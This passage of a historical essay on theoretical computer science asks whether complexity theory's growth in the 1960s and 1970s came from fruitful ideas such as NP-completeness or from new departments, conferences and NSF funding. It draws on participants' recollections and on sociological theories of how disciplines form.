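# Conferences, departments and funding behind theoretical computer science's growth in the 1970s

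## Complexity theory and its institutions from 1960 to 1980

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the time, memory or other resources needed to solve them. It is part of theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of computation, which also covers automata (abstract machines), formal languages, algorithms and the semantics of programs. Complexity theory grew from a few papers in the mid-1960s into an established field by about 1980. During the same period, American universities founded computer science departments, two annual theory conferences developed, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency for basic research, began a grant programme for theoretical computer science.

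Complexity theory and its institutions grew during the same years, which allows two explanations of the field's growth. It may have grown mainly because its concepts and open problems were unusually fruitful (the ideas-first view), or mainly because the people running the new departments, conferences and grant programmes had room for it and reason to favour it (the institutions-first view). Choosing between them requires knowing something about the ideas and the order of events.

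### The cost of computation

In the 1930s Alan Turing and other logicians asked which problems a mechanical procedure can solve at all. Turing's model was an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one step at a time. Complexity theorists ask how the time or memory such a machine needs to solve a problem grows as the input gets longer. This rate of growth matters far more than the speed of the machine. A procedure that takes n² steps on an input of length n needs 10,000 steps when n is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

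Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, researchers at General Electric, gave this a general form in 1965. They counted time as the number of steps a Turing machine takes and memory as the number of tape cells it touches, each as a function of input length. *A Short History of Computational Complexity* (Fortnow and Homer, 2002) begins its account of the field with their paper. The paper contains the first hierarchy theorems, which establish that machines with more time or memory can solve more problems. If one memory allowance, s₁(n), becomes negligible beside another, s₂(n), as the input length n grows, then, under a technical condition on the two functions, some problem is solvable within s₂ but not within s₁. The proof uses a method that goes back to Georg Cantor, constructing a problem whose answer differs from that of each machine with the smaller allowance on at least one input.

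Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that making a machine uniformly faster does not change the hierarchy. *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing, explains that the levels differ in how solution time varies with problem size, whatever the scale of measurement. Theorists could therefore prove results about computation that would remain true on the next generation of hardware.

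### P, NP and NP-completeness

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Stephen Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official problem statement for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, defines polynomial time to mean that, for some fixed number k, the machine halts within nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. The choice of machine hardly matters, because a Turing machine can generally imitate more efficient models while at most squaring or cubing the running time, and the square or cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Alan Cobham in 1964 and Jack Edmonds in 1965 singled out this class as a mathematical stand-in for efficient computation. It is an imperfect one, since a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps would never finish even on an input of length 10.

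NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Formally, a problem belongs to NP if there are a polynomial-time checking procedure R and a fixed k such that an input w has the answer "yes" exactly when some string y, of length at most |w|ᵏ, passes the check R(w, y). Theorists call y a certificate. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a 2026 post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, one for each pair. Nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every possible group.

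Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can work out the answer does not need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, meaning that any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. The reduction converts each instance of the other problem into an instance of the NP-complete problem with the same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

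It is not obvious that such problems exist. Cook, then at the University of Toronto, proved in 1971 that satisfiability is one. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a logical formula's variables makes the whole formula true. For any NP problem and input, Cook showed how to construct a formula that describes the run of the problem's checking procedure on that input, with variables standing for the unknown certificate. Some assignment makes the formula true exactly when some certificate passes the check.

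A year later Richard Karp, of the University of California, Berkeley, used Cook's results to show that a wide range of familiar problems are also NP-complete, including graph colouring, the knapsack problem and finding a circuit that visits every point of a network once. Cook counts 20 problems that Karp added, while Johnson (2012) counts 19 in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*. Because translations can be chained, each new proof requires only one translation, from a problem already known to be NP-complete.

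A practical algorithm for an NP-complete problem would break most modern cryptography. Cook estimates that solving a restricted form of satisfiability in n² steps would make it possible to factor 200-digit numbers in a few minutes, and the widely used RSA encryption scheme depends on factoring being hard. A practical algorithm would also find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, because formal proofs are quick to check. It would solve many industrial scheduling and routing problems exactly. Fortnow points out that a proof that P equals NP might have none of these effects if the algorithm behind it were too slow to use. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. If they are right, there is no point in looking for a fast, exact method that works on every input of an NP-complete problem.

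The P versus NP question was still open in early December 2026, but its algebraic counterpart had been settled. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof on 23 November of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

### Ideas and institutions side by side

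Theorists of computing had an annual meeting before complexity theory existed. According to Miller's *A Brief History of the IEEE/CS Technical Committee on Mathematical Foundations* (2009), it began in Chicago in October 1960 as a symposium on switching circuits. One of the papers listed in dblp's *1st SWCT 1960* describes a 24-bit binary adder. The meeting is now called the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), and was renamed in 1966 and 1975, according to IEEE, the engineering society that runs it. The other main conference, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), belongs to the ACM, a society for computing, and has been held every year since 1969.

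| Year | Ideas | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | | First Symposium on Switching Circuit Theory and Logical Design |
| 1962 | | Purdue University opens one of the first computer science departments |
| 1964 | Cobham observes that polynomial time does not depend on the machine model | |
| 1965 | Hartmanis and Stearns define time and memory classes; Edmonds equates polynomial time with efficiency | Cornell University opens a department, with Hartmanis as its founder |
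| 1966 | | The switching-circuit symposium becomes Switching and Automata Theory (SWAT) |
| 1967 | Manuel Blum publishes results that hold for any reasonable measure of cost | |
| 1969 | | First STOC, at Marina del Rey, California |
| 1970 | | NSF's Office of Computing Activities and its theory programme, on the National Research Council's dating |
| 1971 | Cook proves satisfiability NP-complete | The third STOC publishes Cook's paper |
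| 1972 | Karp extends the result to about twenty more problems | IBM hosts the conference where Karp presents them |
| 1973 | Leonid Levin's independent version appears in the Soviet Union | |
| 1975 | | SWAT becomes FOCS |
| 1979 | Michael Garey and David Johnson publish *Computers and Intractability*, the standard guide to NP-completeness | |

The date of the NSF office is uncertain, and some accounts put it in 1967. Either year falls before Cook's theorem.

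This order of events rules out the simplest version of each explanation. NP-completeness cannot have created the institutions, because when Cook's paper came out the symposium was eleven years old, STOC was two, and the first departments and the NSF office already existed. STOC cannot have started complexity theory either, because Hartmanis and Stearns, working in a company laboratory, published four years before it first met.

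However, founding dates alone don't settle what caused the growth, because an institution can predate an idea and still owe its later size to it. The symposium's subject also changed. Miller recalls that early speakers worked on using fewer circuits, which were expensive, and that as circuits became cheaper, the main topic became the time and memory that computations needed. That shift was under way before 1971, and one of its causes was the falling price of hardware, which was separate from both the theorems and the conferences.

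### Four meanings of growth

A field can grow in the number of people who hold research posts or earn doctorates in it, in the number of papers it produces, in what its members know, and in its place in the courses, textbooks, prizes and priorities of the wider discipline. Accounts of complexity theory's rise often treat these kinds of growth as one, although they have different causes and can happen at different rates.

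Complexity theorists published many papers in the 1970s and proved many problems NP-complete, but they made almost no progress on the field's central question, whether P equals NP. Cook and Karp had supplied about two dozen NP-complete problems by 1972. By mid-1978 Garey and Johnson had collected some 300, most of those published. At the 1972 IBM conference, John Hopcroft remarked that, for all anyone knew, every problem in NP might be solvable in linear time. He thought it safe to predict that within five years nobody would prove that any of Karp's problems needed more than quadratic time. Johnson noted forty years later that there was still no such proof.

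Complexity theory's rise in standing is harder to date, because the signs of recognition came years apart. By the autumn of 1971, within months of publication, Albert Meyer and Michael Fischer were teaching Cook's results in an algorithms course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cook received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, in 1982, and Karp received it in 1985. Fortnow and Homer write that complexity theory "first flowered" and became central to computer science in the early 1970s, which fits the date of the course better than the dates of the awards.

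The historian Michael Mahoney argues in *The Structures of Computation and the Mathematical Structure of Nature* that a discipline is centred on an agenda, a shared sense of which questions to answer, in what order, and where the answers will lead. Researchers gain standing by solving problems that others recognise as important, and gain even more by adding fruitful new problems to the agenda. By this measure, which does not depend on prizes, the P versus NP question raised the field's standing even though it remained unsolved.

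NSF spending on theory rose by 13 per cent in real terms between 1973 and 1996, but theory's share of the agency's computing research budget fell from 20 to 7 per cent.

These distinctions matter because each explanation accounts most directly for a different kind of growth. A new department adds people, even if it hires them mainly to teach, and a new conference adds places for papers. A new concept adds results, and it may change what other computer scientists think worth knowing. Whether someone credits institutions or ideas for the growth therefore tends to depend on whether they measure it by jobs or by theorems.

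### The counterfactual

Both explanations depend on how complexity theory would have developed by 1980 if the same ideas had had weaker institutional support, or if the same departments, conferences and grants had existed but nobody had discovered NP-completeness.

In 1955 the mathematician John Nash wrote to the US National Security Agency conjecturing that breaking sufficiently complex ciphers takes exponential time, which would imply P ≠ NP. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann asking how far one could improve on exhaustive search in finding proofs. Both letters were private, and no field formed around them. Gödel's became widely known only in 1989 and Nash's in 2012. This is weak evidence that institutions mattered, because the ideas in the letters differed from those that complexity theory developed in the 1970s. Neither man singled out polynomial time in general,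 and neither had Cook's theorem that every problem in NP can be reduced to a single problem.

As a student in Moscow, Levin reached his version of NP-completeness in 1971, the same year as Cook, and his talks on it immediately impressed those who heard them. But the Soviet authorities had refused him a doctorate for political reasons, and his paper did not appear until the second half of 1973. Johnson judges that Levin's influence hardly spread beyond the people who had heard him in person, and that Soviet theorists took up the subject mainly through Cook's and Karp's papers. The same idea seems to have been received differently in the two cases, but not purely because of institutions. Levin's paper was two pages long and omitted the proofs, whereas Karp's showed readers how to produce more results of the same kind.

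Mahoney reports that by 1970, just before Cook's work on NP-completeness, theoretical computer science had its own heading in *Mathematical Reviews*, its own textbooks and its own research agenda. Much of that agenda concerned automata, formal languages and the semantics of programs. Without NP-completeness, more of the same academic posts and conference slots might have gone to this work. The field could have grown about as large, with complexity theory as a smaller part of it. In that case, institutions would explain how large the field became, while ideas such as NP-completeness would explain the mix of topics within it.

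The answer is useful to anyone trying to build a young field, such as alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual work on how to make AI systems pursue intended goals. A funder can pay for academic jobs and conferences, but can't guarantee that someone will find a concept as productive as NP-completeness.

If ideas were the main cause of theory's growth in the 1970s, complexity should have gained ground on other branches of theory after Cook's theorem in 1971, even in countries whose universities and funding differed. If institutions were the main cause, theory should already have been adding people and papers before 1971, and branches with nothing comparable to NP-completeness should have grown as well. Both patterns could appear in the record, since the number of posts could have risen before Cook's theorem and complexity's standing after it.

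## The case that the ideas drove the growth

One argument holds that the supply of good questions did more than new departments and conferences to make theoretical computer science grow. In the early 1970s, complexity theorists had a precisely defined object to study, and a single open question connected problems that had previously seemed unrelated. The problems came from many fields, working on them took little more than paper, and a newcomer could prove something useful within weeks. According to this argument, able people would therefore have taken up the subject wherever they worked.

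### An exact object and a common question

Hartmanis told the historian William Aspray in 2009 that the theory of complexity classes grew out of a paper by Yamada on Turing machines that must print digits at a steady pace. Yamada had studied one time limit, and Hartmanis and Stearns wanted a theory of all such limits, in which every computation would belong to some class. In his Turing Award lecture, *Combinatorics, Complexity, and Randomness*, Karp (1986) recalled that readers of Hartmanis and Stearns's 1965 paper could see that they now had a formal way to ask questions Edmonds had raised informally, such as whether the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, has a polynomial-time algorithm.

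In *An Overview of Computational Complexity*, Cook (1983) conceded that theorists had found no single answer to what counts as one step of a computation. The choice can affect how many steps a problem takes. The fastest method he knew for multiplying two n-digit numbers on a Turing machine took on the order of n log n log log n steps, while a more flexible machine designed by Arnold Schönhage needed only about n. But the same problems belong to P under all the competing models, so theorists could leave the definition of a step unsettled and still know what they were trying to prove.

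By the late 1960s, according to Fortnow and Homer, researchers knew of a sizeable group of practical problems for which nobody had found a fast algorithm, but they had no evidence that the problems were hard for the same reason. Folklore in combinatorial optimisation, the search for the best arrangement among a vast number of possibilities, suggested a connection. People in the field knew that integer programming, which asks whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution in whole numbers, could express most of the problems they met, and George Dantzig had published a paper on the theme in 1960. When Karp read Cook's paper, he realised that it turned this folklore into something one could prove about a particular problem.

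Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of his 1972 paper *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, listed three problems he had tried and failed to classify: linear programming, testing whether a number is prime, and graph isomorphism, which asks whether two networks have the same structure. Other researchers later found polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming in 1979 and primality in 2002. Classification therefore separated difficult problems that nobody had been able to tell apart, and the unclassified ones gave researchers something to work on.

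### What a newcomer could prove

Johnson was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in early 1972 when Albert Meyer offered him a problem and told him, "You don't need to know anything – you just have to be clever."

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. An independent set is a group of nodes with no edge between any two of them. A vertex cover is a group of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. The independent set problem is to decide whether a given graph has an independent set of k nodes, and the vertex cover problem is to decide whether it has a vertex cover of a given size. Suppose a student knows that the independent set problem is NP-complete and wants to prove the same for vertex cover.

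A graph has five nodes, A, B, C, D and E, and edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and B–D. The nodes A, C and E form an independent set because no edge joins any two of them. The other two nodes, B and D, form a vertex cover because every edge ends at B, D or both.

The same is true in every graph. If S is an independent set, no edge has both ends in S, so each edge has at least one end outside S, and the nodes outside S form a vertex cover. Conversely, if the nodes outside S form a vertex cover, no edge has both ends in S, so S is independent. A graph with n nodes therefore has an independent set of k nodes exactly when it has a vertex cover of n − k nodes.

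This gives the reduction, which keeps the graph and replaces k with n − k. In the five-node graph, there is an independent set of three nodes exactly when there is a vertex cover of two. The translation takes one subtraction, so a fast algorithm for vertex cover would also solve independent set quickly, and through it every problem in NP. The student now only has to check that vertex cover is in NP. It is, because anyone can test a proposed cover by going through the edges one at a time.

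The proof of Johnson's first result was hardly longer. Bin packing is the problem of deciding whether a list of numbers between 0 and 1 can be divided into k groups that each add up to no more than 1. When k is 2 and the list adds up to 2, each group must add up to exactly 1. That special case is a version of the subset sum problem, which was on Karp's list. Johnson described the proof to Karp over lunch at the 1972 IBM conference, the first he had attended, and was embarrassed to realize as he spoke how trivial it was. Bin packing still became the subject of his thesis, and his work on algorithms that solve it approximately got him a job at Bell Labs.

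Not every reduction was this easy. Karp found most of his own easily but failed on the problem of finding a circuit that visits every point of an undirected network once. Eugene Lawler and Robert Tarjan each found that reduction. The range of difficulty helped because beginners and experts could both work on the same question. But Johnson's adviser, Meyer, also knew which problem to give him, and a clever student without someone like Meyer nearby would have found it harder to know where to start.

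### From 21 problems to 300

Karp's 1972 list had 21 problems, including satisfiability and a restricted form of it that Cook had already covered. Karp's 1975 journal version listed 25, some of them from Garey and Johnson. This was only a selection, and other people were proving many more problems NP-complete. By mid-1978 Garey and Johnson had gathered about 300 for their book, an average of roughly one new problem every eight days from the spring of 1972.

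The dates suggest that much of the torrent of NP-complete problems came before the book's publication in 1979, although the National Research Council writes that the book unleashed it. Johnson copied the results by hand onto file cards as other researchers published them, and in 1978 it was still possible to aim for complete coverage. The book eventually sold more than 50,000 copies, but it could have sped up only the work that came after it.

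The count of 300 problems is good evidence that the method was productive, but much weaker evidence of how many people took up the subject. Garey and Johnson looked for gaps in the literature and filled many of them with their own proofs, which they cited as unpublished, so the list partly reflects their effort.

### Many trades and little equipment

Karp had met the same difficulty in two unrelated problems before he had a name for it. At IBM from 1959 he worked on a program to design switching circuits with as few components as possible. The program searched through the possible circuits, starting with those that had the fewest components, but the number of circuits rose so fast that it could only solve toy examples. With Michael Held he also worked on the travelling salesman problem. Karp calculated that checking every tour of 20 cities at a million tours a second would take more than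 a thousand years. Held and Karp eventually found a way to rule out most tours without examining them, and solved cases with as many as 65 cities.

Other NP-complete problems came from elsewhere in computing and industry. Johnson came to bin packing through a paper on allocating computer memory. Karp listed laying out integrated circuits, scheduling the football league's games and routing school buses as typical examples of combinatorial search. He said the hundreds of problems that followed his own came from virtually every field that used computation. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and scheduling, recognised the subject as theirs and gave Garey and Johnson's book their 1979 Lanchester Prize. People in operations research had struggled with such problems for more than 30 years, according to the prize citation in *David S. Johnson*, a page kept by INFORMS, the field's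 professional society.

Because its sources were varied, the field was unlikely to run out of material and its results could interest people outside it, but this did not guarantee that practitioners would care. By the mid-1970s Karp was troubled that methods with no theoretical guarantee, such as Shen Lin and Brian Kernighan's for the travelling salesman problem, gave nearly optimal answers on realistic cases. He spent several years trying to explain their success by studying how simple methods perform on random inputs. He later judged that this work had succeeded technically but had limited influence, because nobody could show that random inputs resembled real ones.

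The work was also cheap. Running Held and Karp's program took an IBM computer, but a problem could be proved NP-complete with pencil and paper, and Johnson kept the whole known literature in a plastic box. Low cost fits the ideas-first and institutions-first views equally well. A researcher could switch to complexity without asking anyone for a laboratory. But the National Research Council observes that inexpensive theory also suited the NSF's practice of making grants to individual researchers, so a new department or a funder could support a great deal of it. Theorists still needed salaries, and Hartmanis and Stearns had full-time research jobs at General Electric, where they did no teaching and could choose what to study.

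### Converging agendas

Mahoney argues that a discipline is a shared agenda. If so, NP-completeness attracted people because it supplied hundreds of recognised problems. In Mahoney's account, a new agenda can form when researchers in several established fields run into the same problem, approach it at first with different methods, and gradually develop questions and techniques that belong to none of those fields.

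Theoretical computer science drew on ideas from several fields. Electrical engineers studying circuits and logicians studying idealised nerve cells both arrived at the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Edward Moore and Stephen Kleene published papers on it in the same volume in 1956 without taking account of each other's work. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott brought the two lines of work together in 1959. Marcel-Paul Schützenberger, who had been working on codes, supplied the algebra. The linguist Noam Chomsky supplied a classification of grammars, and proved in 1962 that one class of them generates exactly the languages that a finite automaton with a stack, a simple kind of extra memory, can recognise. In the same year, Seymour Ginsburg and Gordon Rice found that this class covered parts of the programming language Algol.

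In Mahoney's history, people came to theory by following questions from the fields they already worked in, as the ideas-first view would predict. However, he mentions complexity theory only briefly, so his account can help explain why theoretical computer science existed by 1970, but not why complexity theory rose so quickly afterwards.

Judging from other sources, complexity theory also brought together separate lines of research. Cook came from logic and was interested in automatic theorem proving, which is why his central problem was about logical formulas. Karp came from optimisation, and recalled that Cook's paper connected that subject to complexity theory for him. A third line came from the theory of computable functions. Kurtz (1999), in *The History of Complexity Theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, quotes another contributor who saw complexity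 theory as a reform of that older subject, which critics had attacked for ignoring limits on time and memory.

NP-completeness also immediately raised new questions, such as whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee a nearly optimal answer to a problem when none was known that could solve it exactly. In 1974 Sartaj Sahni and Teofilo Gonzalez proved that, for the general travelling salesman problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a tour within any constant factor of the shortest unless P equals NP. Johnson outlines the proof. Start with a network of n points and ask whether some circuit along its links visits every point once, which is an NP-complete problem. Treat the points as cities, and set the distance between two of them to 1 if a link joins them and to kn if not. If the circuit exists, the shortest tour has length n. If it does not, every tour uses at least one of the long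 distances and is longer than kn. An algorithm that always came within a factor of k of the shortest tour would therefore reveal whether the circuit exists. In the mid-1970s Leonard Berman and Hartmanis studied how NP-complete problems relate to one another. They conjectured that all of them are essentially the same problem, because efficient, reversible translations connect any two. Fortnow and Homer describe years of work on the structure of NP-complete problems that grew out of this conjecture.

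Researchers still needed contact with one another to share an agenda, however. Schützenberger and Chomsky both spoke at a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1956, some years before they wrote together. John McCarthy set out a programme for a mathematical theory of computation in the early 1960s, but according to Mahoney it won little support in the United States. It did better in Europe, where people were already trying to define the meaning of Algol programs. The quality of McCarthy's questions alone cannot explain this difference, since the questions were the same in both places.

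### What participants remember

Hartmanis's years at General Electric offer something close to a controlled comparison, because his employer and his freedom stayed the same from one project to the next while the ideas changed. He admired Claude Shannon's information theory and tried to build something similar for computing, but little came of the paper he wrote about entropy. He then did a good deal of work with Stearns on finite automata, which other people joined and which he later called "parlor-type mathematics". Complexity classes came out of the same laboratory and spread. He told Aspray that the first public presentation, at the switching-circuit symposium in 1964, went over very well and that many computer scientists followed. This is his own recollection, 45 years later, of the work that made his name, and he may understate the success of automata theory, which was thriving by Mahoney's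 account.

Cook played down his own part in *An Interview with Stephen A. Cook* (Frana, 2012). Asked whether the subject had been on many people's minds, he said that there had been "something in the air" and that his definition and theorem had crystallised it. He had not realised how many natural problems would turn out to be NP-complete. He credited Karp with that, and remembered him touring the country to talk about these problems and coming up with new ones.

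These accounts all describe the ideas as exciting, but the people who wrote them had reason to think so. Three of the main witnesses, Hartmanis, Karp and Cook, won the Turing Award for the work they describe. Researchers who spent the same years on ideas that led nowhere have been asked for their recollections less often. Hartmanis (1981), in *Observations About the Development of Theoretical Computer Science*, called his account subjective and said that it dealt mainly with the areas that interested him. Mahoney warns of a related distortion. Once a field has an orderly presentation, its concepts can look as if they had always been there, so a historian has to record how they arose before that happens.

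Insiders also tend to leave out where people worked. Fortnow and Homer move from theorem to theorem, and they describe Cook as a Harvard graduate student when he proved his. He had left Harvard in 1966 for Berkeley's mathematics department, which refused him tenure in 1970. Cook told Frana that his field may have been too new for mathematicians to accept, and that he easily got offers from computer science departments, including Yale's. He chose Toronto and published the theorem the following year. Karp's lecture gives more of these details. He says that Rabin, who was visiting IBM, broadened his view of logic and computability during their long daily commute together. Such colleagues were an advantage of working at IBM, but histories made up of results rarely mention them.

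### Can good ideas lie unused?

The main objection to the ideas-first view is that a fruitful idea has no effect without people who have the time and training to use it. The letters of Gödel and Nash did not start a field. Levin's results had little influence beyond his talks, although one listener in 1972 called them a turning point.

A defender of the ideas-first view can answer that most of the unused ideas were incomplete. Dantzig had the idea of a universal problem in 1960 but no way to prove that a problem was universal. At IBM in the mid-1960s, Karp wondered whether reductions, which logicians already used to compare unsolvable problems, could be used in complexity theory, but he could not see how. He had an excellent post and some of the best colleagues in the world, but he lacked Cook's definition. Once he had it, he produced his list in less than a year.

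NP-completeness also spread faster than growth in the number of posts after 1971 can explain. Cook's paper came out at STOC in 1971 and was being taught in a university course by that autumn. Karp first presented his results at an informal seminar at the home of Donald Knuth, a Stanford computer scientist, and a few months later at the IBM conference. In October 1973 Knuth wrote to many of the field's experts to ask for a better name than "polynomial complete", suggesting "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous". His correspondents wrote in "NP-complete" instead, and he declared it the winner in January 1974. Training a doctoral student takes longer than that, so the first people to take up NP-completeness must mostly have been in posts or doctoral programmes already.

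These researchers still needed places to work and meet in 1971, however. Cook was in a computer science department after mathematicians had turned him down, Meyer was teaching an algorithms course in which he could include a result only months old, and IBM could host a conference where a student might sit across the table from Karp. The rapid spread of the ideas is strong evidence that they changed what these researchers worked on, but it doesn't explain how so many of them came to be in a position to make that change.

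## The case that institutions drove the growth

When Cook and Karp published their results, many of the researchers who took them up already had posts, students and conferences to attend. Proponents of the institutions-first view treat this as the main fact to explain. They argue that a field grows when and where positions appear, because promising ideas are fairly common but positions in which someone can spend a career on them are rare. Their argument draws heavily on the work of sociologists who studied how other disciplines began.

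### Careers and new disciplines

Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology became a discipline in Germany in the late nineteenth century. Most sciences go through a long period of scattered work before growth takes off. If ideas were enough to produce more ideas, they reasoned, growth would accelerate from the first good one. They counted 34 general works on experimental and physiological psychology in the decade to 1866, and 246 in the decade to 1896. They concluded that the ideas needed for a new discipline are usually available for a long time and in several places, and that growth starts where people come to see those ideas as the basis of a new occupation as well as an interesting subject.

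In Germany the crowded field was physiology, where universities created fifteen chairs between 1850 and 1864. After that nearly every university had one, and the holders, who were about the same age, kept them for decades. Between 1873 and 1910 the number of full professors rose only from 19 to 21 in physiology, compared with 40 to 48 in philosophy. Among scholars who qualified to teach in the 1870s, 24 per cent of those in medicine remained lecturers, compared with 14 per cent of those in philosophical subjects.

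Wilhelm Wundt was a physiologist who spent 17 years as a lecturer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt*, Heidelberg passed him over in 1871 when Hermann von Helmholtz's chair fell vacant. He took a philosophy chair at Zürich in 1874 and a better one at Leipzig a year later. Philosophy had lower standing than physiology, so the move threatened his status as a scientist. He protected that status by bringing laboratory methods into philosophy and declaring that this made it a science. Ben-David and Collins call this role hybridisation, in which someone who changes fields applies the old field's methods to the new field's material.

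They distinguish it from merely combining ideas. Gustav Fechner had already brought experiments into philosophical psychology in the 1850s, but they class him as a forerunner because he trained no school of followers. By their definition, a founder has students who become psychologists themselves. Of the 37 American psychologists in their sample, only William James had no predecessor in the field, and most of the others were trained by the German founders or their students. France had comparable ideas, but its most prestigious institution, the Collège de France, created chairs for outstanding individuals and gave them no students to train.

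The career mechanism is less well supported than this summary may suggest. Ben-David and Collins name five German founders, and only Wundt came from physiology. The other four began as philosophers and adopted experimental methods, perhaps because they saw physiologists moving into their field.

Some careers in complexity theory resemble Wundt's. Hartmanis had a doctorate in mathematics and brought theorems to a subject that had few. He had no students at General Electric, so by Ben-David and Collins's definition he became a founder only when a university hired him. At Cornell he trained a great many. W. Richards Adrion, who directed the NSF theory programme from 1976 to 1978, told Aspray (1990), in *An Interview with W. Richards Adrion*, that one could see "camps" of Hartmanis's students and of Albert Meyer's spreading across the universities. Cook's move from mathematics at Berkeley to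 computer science at Toronto resembles Wundt's even more closely. However, the parallel can explain the growth of a whole field only if mathematicians in general had better prospects in computer science than in mathematics. Hartmanis and Stearns also had secure company jobs when they did their first work on complexity, so they had no need to rescue their careers.

### Intellectual movements

Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, compared successful and unsuccessful attempts to change a field. They treat such attempts much as other sociologists treat political movements. A scientific or intellectual movement, in their definition, is a collective effort to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars. They offer four propositions:

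- A movement is more likely to emerge when people of high standing are dissatisfied with the main ideas of the day.
- It is more likely to succeed when it has access to key resources, such as jobs and funding.
- It does better when it has more places in which members can meet and recruit others, such as laboratories, conferences and departments.
- Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that matter to others in the field.

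The propositions about resources and meeting places fit theoretical computer science well, but the requirement of resistance is harder to satisfy. Alvin Thaler, a mathematician and NSF programme director, told Aspray (1990), in *An Interview with Alvin Thaler*, that he was not sure the theory of computing was an intellectual discipline in its own right, or that it served the needs of technology, though he admitted he was generalising very broadly. His doubts suggest that theorists still had sceptics to persuade in 1990, but they aren't evidence that complexity theorists had to defeat an established school around 1970.

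Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and that the ones that win are those whose champions organise support for them. He also acknowledged that case studies, on which much of this research depends, do not by themselves produce general knowledge. The blog post *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) criticises Frickel and Gross for listing favourable conditions but giving little detail on how particular institutions, networks or sources of money changed particular cases. Anyone applying their theory to computing has to supply that detail from the field's history.

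### Theory as evidence that computing was a science

Computer science departments were new, and their subject could look like a technical service for other people's research. Theorems were one way to show that it was a science. Thomas Keenan, an NSF officer, said that "computer science had achieved the title 'computer science' without much science in it", so he and his colleagues at the agency decided that "to be a science you had to have theory". The National Research Council quotes him from *The Social and Intellectual Shaping of a New Mathematical Discipline* (1996), William Aspray, Andrew Goldstein and Bernard Williams's study of the NSF's part in the rise of theoretical computer science.

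Keenan added that the NSF wanted more than a separate theory programme, so its officers encouraged applicants to give every computing proposal some theoretical basis. If the officers did so consistently, researchers who built compilers or operating systems had a practical reason to learn some theory, or to want a theorist in their department. Theory could then gain influence well beyond the work funded by theory grants.

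This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because it comes from someone who helped make the decisions and who does not attribute them to the quality of any particular theorem. But it is only one official's recollection of a funding agency. Universities may have reasoned the same way, but that needs separate evidence. Adrion recalled that three people came in to start Cornell's department and that two of them, Hartmanis and Patrick Fischer, were clearly theorists. That shows how strong theory was there from the beginning, but not whether Cornell wanted theorists to make computing respectable or simply hired the best people it could get.

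The need for legitimacy also explains the growth of theory better than the growth of complexity in particular, because automata theorists and people working on the semantics of programs proved theorems too. Complexity may have had an advantage because it looked more like a natural science. Hartmanis described it to Aspray as the study of "the quantitative laws that govern computation", and physicists and engineers would have recognised a search for quantitative laws. But Hartmanis said this in 2009, and nothing in Keenan's statement suggests that the NSF preferred complexity to other kinds of theory.

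### Research without a laboratory

A new department could start doing theory immediately. According to Adrion, the usual theory grant paid for a summer salary, one student or none, and travel to FOCS. Experimental computing needed machines that most departments did not have. In *An Interview with Bruce Barnes* (Aspray, 1990), Barnes, who ran the theory programme before Adrion, said that a typical department in the mid-1970s relied on its university's computer centre. He recalled almost no experimental research outside the universities supported by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Adrion named only the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as having facilities that let them compete with the laboratories of companies such as IBM and Xerox.

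Theory may have been the only kind of research in which the other departments could hope to compete. A department that hired five theorists could have a national reputation within a few years, while five people who wanted to build operating systems would have spent those years trying to get equipment. Institutions would then have played a large part in the outcome even if nobody intended to favour theory.

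Changes at departments that later received equipment give this argument some support. In the early 1980s the NSF began making large grants for departmental computing facilities. Adrion, who ran the programme, said that Cornell, Wisconsin and Yale won grants in an early round partly because reviewers liked the idea of theorists turning to experimental work. By 1990, he said, Cornell and Wisconsin had strong systems groups and looked almost nothing like they had in 1981. If theorists there changed direction once they had machines, the lack of machines had probably helped to keep them in theory. Adrion had reason to speak well of his own programme, though, and these departments had already been doing a little experimental work with smaller equipment grants.

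Adrion recalled that when theoretical and practical projects on the same subject competed for NSF money, reviewers tended to score the theoretical proposals higher because they were clearer and better designed. He blamed the habits of large defence projects, whose members could ask for money to build something and see whether it worked, and so had little practice in explaining what a small experiment would prove. A theorist could state the question, the known results and the next step in a few pages. Both the NSF's application process and its small grants therefore suited theory.

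### Enough people to work on one another's problems

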